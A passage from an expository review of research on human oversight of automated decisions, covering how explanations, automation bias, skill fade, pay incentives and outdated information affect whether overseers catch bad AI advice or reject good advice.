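Suppose the salad is due first, but the corrupted advice sends the player to the gather station, where the ingredients are, to start on the pasta. The advice alone looks sensible, because she has to fetch ingredients for every meal. Adding that she will pick up a tomato doesn't help, since the salad needs one too. But if the advice includes a causal link, "for the pasta", and the screen shows that the salad is due first, she can see that the order is wrong. A causal link that names all three meals as reasons to chop a tomato wouldn't show her this, because it includes the right meal whichever one the step is meant for.

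Players who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad suggestions than the other two groups did, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games, the one with an Asian-themed menu. In that game, they did better than each of the other groups by about one standard deviation, judging by the published test statistics. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect in the other game. All three groups followed good suggestions about equally often, so the subgoals seem to have helped players tell good suggestions from bad ones rather than just making them more suspicious.

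Some of the benefit may have come from learning. In a final game without advice, players who had earlier seen subgoals with corrupted advice delivered meals with less delay than those who had seen the corrupted advice alone. The players shown subgoals may have avoided bad suggestions partly because they already knew what to do next.

The explanation also suited the kind of error tested. Das and colleagues always created bad advice by switching to another meal, and the subgoal in the explanation named the meal. If they had swapped two steps within the same meal, the subgoal would have been the same for the right and wrong actions and given the player no clue.

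Explanations have also helped in tasks other than planning. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of AI-assisted mushroom hunting, one of them at a science and art festival. Visual explanations led people to trust the AI more appropriately and make more correct decisions in a task where mistakes can be dangerous.

### Rationales that win agreement

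The evidence for persuasion comes mostly from studies of language models, which can write a fluent case for almost any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition. They made 3,002 decisions without AI, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale. Adding the rationales made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

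*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, shows that the extra agreement came from subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. Evaluators followed the advice on these criteria 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts. The pattern was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators.

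Accepting bad advice in this experiment often meant turning down a good idea. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, which compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Evaluators who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they rejected more entries that the panel would have kept. In this version, bare recommendations improved decisions compared with working alone, but recommendations with rationales did not. In the 2025 conference paper, both kinds of help improved decisions. The two versions differ on whether rationales cancel the benefit of the advice, but rationales did not add to it in either version. The panel's verdicts were opinions about untested ideas, so some of the evaluators' "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements.

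GPT-4 generated each rationale as plausible text to accompany its recommendation. Lane and colleagues stress that such rationales don't reveal the model's internal workings. An evaluator who found one convincing learned that someone could make a good case for rejecting the entry, but not necessarily what led GPT-4 to recommend rejection.

Even so, a rationale can give a sceptical reader claims to dispute. Lane and colleagues tracked evaluators' mouse activity. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale to read. Looking more closely may have helped them find flaws, or they may have done so because they already disagreed.

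*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested how much an AI agent can influence judgement calls in data analysis. Fifty practitioners analysed data with an agent that made the best honest case for one of two defensible methods, chosen by coin flip. They went along with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because both methods were defensible, this shows that the agent influenced their choices, but not that it led them into error. The agent always gave both a recommendation and an argument, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

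The evidence that fluent explanations persuade people to accept an AI's mistakes is weaker than it first appeared. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people recovered from an AI's mistake 16.2% of the time when given a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when given only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. The paper's August 2026 revision kept these percentages but reported that the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The researchers dropped the original title, *The Persuasion Paradox*, and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

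### Higher accuracy with just as much automation bias

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a board-style game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet with explanations, people finished faster, often made more accurate decisions, and did not find the work more demanding.

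These results are compatible, because accuracy also counts the good recommendations that people accept. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are good. Without explanations, a group accepts 80% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. With explanations, it accepts 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, even though it accepts more bad recommendations.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
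|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74% |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% |

Accuracy rises by six points even though the group catches fewer errors. Whether the explanations are worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting bad advice is more than four times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the group in this example does better without the explanations.

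An experiment with a simulated ship had a similar result. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants which features of the situation an imperfect collision-avoidance aid took into account. Participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better as a result, although the information might have been expected to help them see what the aid was ignoring and reject its advice more often. Greater compliance helps when an aid is usually right and people have been ignoring it, but it doesn't show that they can recognise its mistakes.

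*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports more encouraging evidence from a task in which participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Transparency about the automation's advice helped people decide more accurately when to use it, although the paper notes that transparency can also make people more likely to agree. Information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. This is another reason to be cautious about Cohen and colleagues' comparison, in which a confidence figure seemed to work better than an explanation.

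### When people know something the AI doesn't

The convoy supervisors had to remember messages that the agent lacked. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) removed the need for memory by showing people the missing fact when they made each decision. Their 752 online participants decided whether to hire each of a series of candidates, using ratings from 1 to 5 and ten examples of past decisions. A formula generated the correct answers from three ratings, for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on fit.

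In the first 20 rounds, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. In the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI still couldn't. In each round, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision, initial or final. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

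| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

With the extra rating, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and became more accurate. But the groups that saw reasoning gained less from the rating than the group that saw none, and the group that saw the extensive version gained about a sixth less. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to trust the AI too much and leads them to make less use of what only they know.

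The size of that effect is uncertain because the researchers measured each group's gain from its own starting point. They report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. A group that starts higher has less room to improve, so part of the shortfall may reflect better decisions in the first 20 rounds rather than worse ones in the second 20. Agreeing with the AI isn't necessarily a mistake, since a candidate with poor ratings for education and experience may also be a poor fit.

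The design rules out some other reasons for the result. Participants had already committed to an answer, so they weren't using the recommendation to avoid thinking. They also knew exactly what the AI had left out. The brief and extensive versions had similar effects, which suggests that shortening the text would not solve the problem.

Maes et al. argue that explanations from language models mislead when they are both inaccurate and persuasive. The hiring task suggests that an explanation with no false statements can also mislead. The AI may describe a candidate's education and experience correctly and weigh them sensibly, but still make a case for hiring someone whose personality rating is 1.

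### True statements that people can't use

Engineers sometimes describe what a robot may do in a formal specification, a set of precise logical rules. Such a specification is about as truthful as an explanation can be, because it states the limits the robot's plans must obey. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could judge a robot's behaviour using a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for rules about what must happen and when.

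The 62 participants checked rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag. To win, a robot on the blue team had to avoid the red robots, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid (every plan that obeyed the rules would win), impossible to satisfy, or unsafe (some plan that obeyed the rules would lose). For example, "Reach the flag and never touch a red robot" is unsafe, even though it sounds sensible, because it permits a robot to take the flag and never return.

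Participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and always answering "valid" would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were right more than half the time when a specification was valid but less than half the time when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To expose a bad specification, they had to find a losing plan among those it permitted.

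Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People with experience of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers claiming that such specifications were interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. A year later, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning as a remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*.

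The study had no group that judged the robots without a specification, so it can't show whether having one helped. It does show that people can have a true and complete description of what a robot may do and still approve dangerous behaviour. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot left its users much less to work out, because it had already searched for alternatives and showed them one to three specific routes to compare.

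People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them predict what a system will do. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 participants the same self-driving car policy as text, a program or a decision tree. Participants found the text more usable, but they predicted the car's behaviour better from the tree.

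### An explanation inherits its planner's errors

The results of these experiments may differ partly because the researchers planted different kinds of fault. When a planner computes an explanation from its own model of the world, the trade-offs it describes depend on that model. If the planner's facts are right but its weights are wrong, the explanation shows the user a true trade-off that she can judge by her own priorities. If its facts are wrong, the explanation repeats the errors. This is an inference from separate studies, since none planted both faults in the same planner.

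The delivery robot example shows the difference. The robot proposes Direct when its weights are wrong, and Middle when its map lists Detour as taking 22 minutes. Detour is the best route in both cases, and the robot explains why it rejected Detour.

| What the robot says about taking Detour instead | Wrong weights | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes (really 3) |
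| Fewer expected collisions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fewer private areas | 3 | 1 |
| Value to the user, by the robot's figures | saves $7 | costs $4 more |
| Value to the user, in fact | saves $7 | saves $3 |

A user who does the arithmetic correctly will reject Direct and accept Middle. In the second case, the explanation would leave a user who checked every number sure that the robot was right, but $3 worse off than someone who ignored the figures and chose Detour because it looked quieter.

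The explanation may also feel like extra evidence for the plan, although both come from the same map. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion and made worse decisions as a result.

The robot navigation study fits this account well because its planner had wrong weights but accurate facts. The restaurant game fits too, although its fault was a corrupted action. The subgoal truthfully described what the bad action was for, and the delivery times on the screen showed that the action was out of turn. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning omitted personality fit because the AI had never seen it, so the reasoning could not reveal that a recommendation was wrong. But the account doesn't explain why reasoning also made people use the personality rating less. People knew the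 AI's reasoning left out personality fit, so nothing was hidden from them, and persuasion remains the more likely explanation.

Two of the results don't fit. The convoy agent lacked information, yet its reasons helped supervisors catch bad advice when the map showed hazards on one route. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study had accurate rules but mostly failed to notice the unsafe ones.

The convoy result suggests that an explanation can expose a false belief if it states that belief in a form the overseer can check against something she knows independently. The convoy agent's mention of a possible bomb did this, but "Detour takes 22 minutes" is much harder to check. If the robot added that the figure included a seven-minute wait for a broken lift, a user who had taken that lift that morning would know the figure was wrong. Siu and colleagues' result adds the condition that people must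 be able to carry out the comparison.

Independent knowledge may also explain why the same help affects people differently. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians were better at spotting an AI system's mistakes about skin cancer, while non-experts tended to accept its wrong answers. But in Lane and colleagues' experiment, the rationales swayed evaluators despite their expertise, especially on subjective criteria that could not be settled by looking up a fact.

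We can infer little from the account about rationales like GPT-4's, because the model didn't compute them from an explicit set of weights and predictions. A planner with the wrong weights will reveal a bad trade-off if it reports its figures accurately. A language model can recommend the same route and describe whichever advantages sound best, so its rationale may hide wrong priorities as well as wrong facts. Vered and colleagues' findings don't resolve this either, because automation bias includes accepting bad advice of any kind.

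Researchers could test this account directly by planting both faults in the same planner and giving explanations to half of the participants. If the account is right, explanations should help people reject Direct when the robot has the wrong weights, but make them more likely to accept Middle when it has the wrong time for Detour. Another group could get the same explanations and a floor plan drawn to scale. If those participants noticed that 22 minutes was too long for the distance, explanations should help them with both faults.

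## Why do people miss bad decisions and reject good ones?

An explanation can't help an overseer who never examines it, or one who has already decided that the system is no good. Missing bad decisions and rejecting good ones need to be considered together, because reducing one mistake can increase the other. If a building manager tells the delivery robot's user that its routes are often poor, the user will probably reject more bad routes, but also more good ones.

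### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the altimeter shows the aircraft drifting from its altitude and the pilot doesn't correct it because the autopilot gives no alert.

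*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people don't look at the evidence against a system's advice, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the advice anyway. The paper considers the weak form close to complacency, which is a failure to monitor a system because it seems to be working. Neither form includes a pilot whose instruments agree with the wrong advice, since he has no evidence that it is wrong.

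A person can be right to follow a system despite evidence against its decision. Suppose the robot's user sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear on a bad route as on a good one. If 1% of the robot's routes are bad, the sign raises the probability that this one is bad to about 9%, and she should accept it unless a wrong acceptance would do much more harm than a wrong rejection. If 15% of its routes are bad, the same sign raises the probability to 64%. Researchers therefore can't distinguish bias from reasonable deference without knowing how often the system is wrong, how strong the contrary evidence is and how much harm each mistake would do.

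The best-known example is harder to excuse because cockpit indicators contradicted the automated advice. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied how pilots dealt with an engine fire in a simulator. According to a review by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The review gives only percentages, so it doesn't show how precise the comparison is. It also doesn't show how many pilots failed to look at the indicators and how many looked but believed the checklist.

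The remedy depends on why people follow wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Linda Skitka, Mosier and others in which believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when the contrary evidence was easy to see. When the evidence took effort to find, this belief mattered much less and attention mattered more. So putting the evidence in plain view should help people who are saving effort, but may do little for people who believe computers make better decisions.

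An automated aid can also make people less alert. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid had far lower response rates than those who relied on the instruments alone.

Experience doesn't reliably keep people from missing bad decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, and a study of pilots in which more experienced pilots made more errors of omission.

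### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts correct a mistake less when they think an AI made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five answers, each marked right or wrong, with a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was right and the fair grade was 2. Each teacher saw one version and entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

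| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it came from an AI than from a colleague. The raw difference is 0.20 points, but after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas and colleagues estimate it at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap for a colleague's grade. Labeling the lenient grade as AI made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but in a combined analysis they confirmed that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

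The label explains only a small part of teachers' failure to fully correct the grades. Leaving the harsh grade at 5 would have been an error of 3 points, so teachers corrected only about half of the error on average, regardless of who had supposedly made it. They did even worse with the lenient grade, perhaps because they were reluctant to fail a student.

It isn't clear why direction mattered. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says people read an AI's strictness as competence. In the statistical analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so the ratings may partly be a way of justifying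 what they had just done.

Monash Business School also emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. The effect was significant within these groups and not in their counterparts, but the confidence intervals for some comparisons overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

The list revealed the right answer, so the experiment measured teachers' willingness to override a grade more than their ability to notice an error. Every grade was also wrong, so a teacher who habitually changed other people's grades would have looked like a good overseer.

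### When failures are rare

A person who checks a reliable system rarely finds a mistake, and so has few chances to learn what its mistakes look like. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved their skills.

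*The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a simple model of how such skills fade. Let π be the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ the skill a person gains by dealing with a failure, and γ the skill she loses on each case she leaves to the AI. To keep her skill constant, she has to work through at least this share of cases herself:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Suppose she gains ten times as much skill from dealing with a failure as she loses by leaving a case to the AI. If the AI fails on 10% of cases, she has to work through half of all cases to maintain her skill. If it fails on 1%, she has to work through 91%, which removes most of the benefit of the AI. For radiology, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten.

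The model assumes that people learn only from failures. In a variant, they also learn from checking correct answers. The required share still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure, but the rise can be trivial. If they learn half as much from a correct answer in the example above, the share rises from about 15% to about 17%. How much the paradox matters in practice therefore depends on how much people learn from routine checking.

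### Why attention costs more as systems improve

An employer can try to keep people attentive by paying for results. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes a more general version.

An AI produces a wrong answer with probability p. A worker chooses how much effort to put into checking it, from 0 to 1, and the employer can't observe that effort. In the simplest case, effort e catches a share e of the AI's errors and costs the worker e²/2, here in dollars. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − e). If the employer pays R for each correct answer, the worker's expected gain is

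R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

This is highest when e = Rp. Extra effort affects her pay only when the AI is wrong, so the rarer its errors, the less she gains from checking. To get her to catch 80% of its errors, the employer has to set R at 0.8/p.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Pay needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 15% | $5.33 |
| 5% | $16 |
| 1% | $80 |
| 0.1% | $800 |

The effort costs the worker only 32 cents in every row. In the third row, nearly all of the $80 pays for answers that would have been right without her.

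Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because the AI got most of the checked answers right too. Yin and colleagues prove that for any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the simple rule costs ten times as much, but their general lower bound, which also covers complicated rules, rises by only 50% for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

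The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the employer pays a flat 48 cents per answer but fines the worker $80 for each error she misses. She again has reason to catch 80% of the errors. Her fines then average 16 cents per answer, and the remaining 32 cents is exactly enough to compensate her for her effort. But few people would accept a 48-cent task with a possible $80 fine. The threat of dismissal may work similarly for employees who value their jobs. The model also leaves out professional pride, which leads many people to check carefully.

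Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a $16 bonus, the worker again catches 80% of errors, and the expected bonus is 64 cents per task however good the AI is. This works only if the worker can't tell planted errors from natural ones.

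The bonus scheme could also encourage wrong rejections. In the model, checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but in a real task with yes-or-no answers, a worker could reverse every answer without reading it and collect every bonus. The employer would also need to penalise changes to correct answers, or workers who had been accepting answers without checking them would start rejecting them the same way.

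In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work for managers, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says companies may also delay adopting a better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

### When the best plan looks wrong

An attentive overseer can reject a good plan if her information about the task is out of date. Suppose the robot correctly proposes Detour, which costs her $17, but she doesn't know that someone has left clutter on Middle. She thinks Middle would cost $14, so Detour looks $3 too expensive. Her arithmetic is right, so rechecking it would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

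Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the task, a process they call model reconciliation. The robot could tell the user about every difference between its map and hers, but most of them might have nothing to do with today's route. It could mention only the differences that affect the steps of its plan, but then she would learn that Detour is passable and not that Middle is cluttered. A third option is to make the smallest correction that makes its plan the best one on her map. Each cluttered stretch adds $2 to the expected cost of Middle. If the robot mentioned only one, Middle would still look cheaper, at $16, so it would have to mention two of the three, which raises the cost to $18 and lets her see why Detour is better.

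The smallest correction leaves her map partly wrong, since she still thinks the third stretch is clear. That could make another good plan look bad tomorrow. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a longer kind of explanation that remains valid when the robot explains later plans.

In one experiment, 22 people explained plans to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who could say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between that map and the current one. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest correction that showed the plan was best.

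The 27 participants in the search-and-rescue game then judged a robot's plans and could ask for such corrections. Those who asked for one usually judged the plans correctly. They could also tell when a correction showed that a plan would work but not that it was the best available.

The robot's map was always correct in this game, so participants could safely believe whatever it told them. A robot with the wrong time for Detour could use the same method to mislead a user who had the right one.

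The robot can instead choose a plan that the person already expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a planner weigh the two approaches by minimising

number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

where a higher α makes the planner more willing to explain an unexpected plan than to settle for a worse one. In the search-and-rescue game, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that matched the person's map needed none, but cost 16.

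A planner that always matched people's expectations would cause few wrong rejections, but only by proposing worse plans that people accept. In the delivery example, the robot would take Middle because the user thinks it is clear, and she would approve a plan that costs her $3 more than the one she would have rejected.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People sometimes reject a plan that they would have chosen themselves. Hilburn, Westin and Borst showed this in an experiment with 16 air traffic controllers in Ireland. Westin (2017) describes it in detail in *Strategic Conformance*. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close unless one changed course or speed. Weeks later they faced the same conflicts again, with the maps rotated and the exit points renamed, and received suggestions from what they thought was an automated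 aid. Half of the suggestions were recordings of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solution.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They rejected 64 of 256 solutions they had devised themselves, and afterwards reported that they hadn't recognised any of them.

These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes. The researchers had told the controllers that each suggestion would resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do so, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Some controllers may also have improved with practice and found a better solution. But the controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, and they rejected their own at more than half that rate. Much of what looks like disagreement with a machine may therefore be ordinary variation in a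 person's own choices.

Later studies support this explanation. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees resolve the same conflict four times, disguised to hide the repetition. Most were consistent in some general respect, such as which aircraft ended up behind the other. But eight of the 14 moved one aircraft in two attempts and the other aircraft in the remaining two. A controller shown a recording of their own solution could therefore think it was wrong the next time they faced the same conflict.

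There is less support for the idea that controllers reject suggestions because they come from a machine. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the label could have made little difference. Some said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. Nine trainees accepted 78% of suggestions based on their own solutions and 67% of those based on a colleague's, but with 36 suggestions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

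The Irish controllers also accepted more suggestions when their workload was higher, 75% in busy traffic compared with 57% in light traffic. Westin thinks they may not have fully evaluated the suggestions under time pressure. This did little harm because every suggestion was safe, but the same habit could have led them to accept dangerous ones if there had been any.

### Losing trust after a mistake

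Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount or override a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still performs better than people do. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others as evidence, and argue that people can trust automation too little as well as too much. The same user could accept a robot's decisions without checking them for months, then reject them all after its first collision.

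People's trust in an AI may depend on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI by the features of a task that matter for human performance. If so, a robot that gets stuck at an open door would lose a lot of trust, because any person could walk through. Its user might then override its routes even if they were excellent.

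### Does rejection still help when the system is better?

As systems improve, a larger share of the plans that people reject will be good ones. When 15% of plans are bad, the reviewer from the earlier example, who rejects 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, does better than someone who accepts every plan. If only 1% are bad, and her rejection rates and the cost of each mistake stay the same, she does worse than that person by $1.18 per plan. She does worse whenever fewer than about 2.4% of plans are bad.

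She can avoid the harm by becoming more reluctant to reject plans. At the best threshold for a 1% error rate, she saves about 17 cents per plan, not counting her pay. Even that saving depends on the remaining errors being as easy to spot as the old ones, which is unlikely if the system's designers have already removed the obvious ones.

Berger and colleagues' data suggest that people don't make this adjustment well enough. People kept 80% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but they also kept 66% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. At these rates, if we count only disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right, letting people decide gives more correct answers than always following the AI only if the AI is wrong in at least 45% of them. An AI that is clearly better than its users will be wrong less often than that. The calculation treats all errors as equally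 serious and combines very different tasks, but it supports the argument that overseers with no information of their own become less useful as systems improve.

The main reply is that overseers often have information of their own. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants became much more accurate when they could see a rating that the AI lacked. A better AI could not have made up for that missing rating with the two it had. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and also receives an AI's recommendation. If the person combines the two imperfectly, the AI's help can make decisions worse. One such error is correlation neglect, which means mistaking repeated evidence for an independent second opinion.

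Preferences are another reason to keep the overseer. Even a robot that predicts every collision perfectly can't tell from those predictions whether its user considers a collision as bad as losing ten minutes or three. When asked for comments, the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment raised concerns about both missing information and preferences. Some doubted that an AI would know that a student had been ill or had missed lessons because a teacher was absent. One asked how to grade a girl whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations concerned moral or personal circumstances, and the rest concerned technical limits.

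The reply has limits too. Some private information and preferences needn't stay private, since schools can record illness and users can tell a robot what they prefer. People also express their preferences inconsistently, as the controllers did when they rejected their own solutions, so an override is only weak evidence that the system has its user's priorities wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who defer to a system against the evidence fail in their moral duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. This duty is a reason to make people think before they accept a plan, but it doesn't make their rejections more accurate.

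Private information is most valuable when the overseer knows which decisions it affects. Suppose that 1% of the robot's routes are bad, and that all of them fall on the 2% of days when the user has received a relevant email. Half the routes on those days are then bad. If she reviews only those routes, with the same skill and costs as the reviewer, she saves an average of 78 cents per route across all days, compared with 17 cents for reviewing every route at the best threshold, and does a fiftieth of the work. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly argues that when a system's weaknesses are predictable, people can concentrate their attention where it is likely to fail. But nobody reviews the other 98% of routes, so this approach fails if the robot starts making mistakes for a reason that no email mentions.

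## How do researchers judge the reasons people give?

When an overseer overrides a system's decision, researchers can't tell why from the override alone. She may have found a better route, misread the map or pressed the wrong button. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to ask for her justification, the reason she gives for accepting or rejecting the decision, and judge whether it is good.

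### What a correct verdict leaves open

In Sukkerd and colleagues' robot navigation study, each participant answered three accept-or-reject questions. Someone guessing at random would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. If everyone in a control group of 49 guessed without looking at the map, about six would get perfect scores.

With explanations, participants had about a 75% chance of rejecting a bad plan. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed at random, half knew it and another quarter guessed correctly, so a third of the correct rejections were luck. The real proportion was probably smaller, because unsure participants tended to accept plans.

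Sukkerd and colleagues treat a correct verdict on the robot's plan as a sign that the participant understood its reasoning. But a participant could find a better route on the map and reject the plan without learning anything about the robot's priorities.

Suppose the delivery robot's map again gives 22 minutes for Detour instead of 15, so the robot proposes Middle at $20 although Detour would cost the user $17. She should reject Middle, but she could have a sound or unsound reason for either accepting or rejecting it. In the next table, a reason is sound if it follows from her own priorities and from information she had grounds to believe.

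| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects Middle (right) | "I walked Detour yesterday in 15 minutes, so it would cost me $17." | "Middle is the slowest route." |
| Accepts Middle (wrong) | "Detour would take 22 minutes and cost me $24, so Middle is cheaper." | "The robot planned this carefully, so it must be right." |

A study that records only verdicts counts both rejections as successes. But Middle isn't the slowest route, and a user who believes it is the slowest could reject it on a day when it is the best. Such a study also counts both acceptances as the same failure, although they need different remedies. A better map would fix the mistake of the user who compared $20 with $24, but the user who relied on the robot's careful planning would have accepted any route it proposed.

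### Testing a reason

Researchers who plant a fault can check whether a person's reason names it. They can also check whether the reason is true, and whether it is enough to make another option better by the person's own priorities. A reason can pass some of these checks and fail others.

| Reason for rejecting Middle | Names the planted fault? | True? | Enough to prefer Detour? |
|---|---|---|---|
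| "Detour takes 15 minutes, not 22." | Yes | Yes | Yes, Detour is then $3 cheaper |
| "The robot's time for Detour is too long." | Yes | Yes | Only if Detour takes less than 18 minutes |
| "Middle crosses a private area and Detour doesn't." | No | Yes | No, this is worth $2 to her and Detour takes three minutes longer |
| "Middle is the slowest route." | No | No | It would be if it were true |

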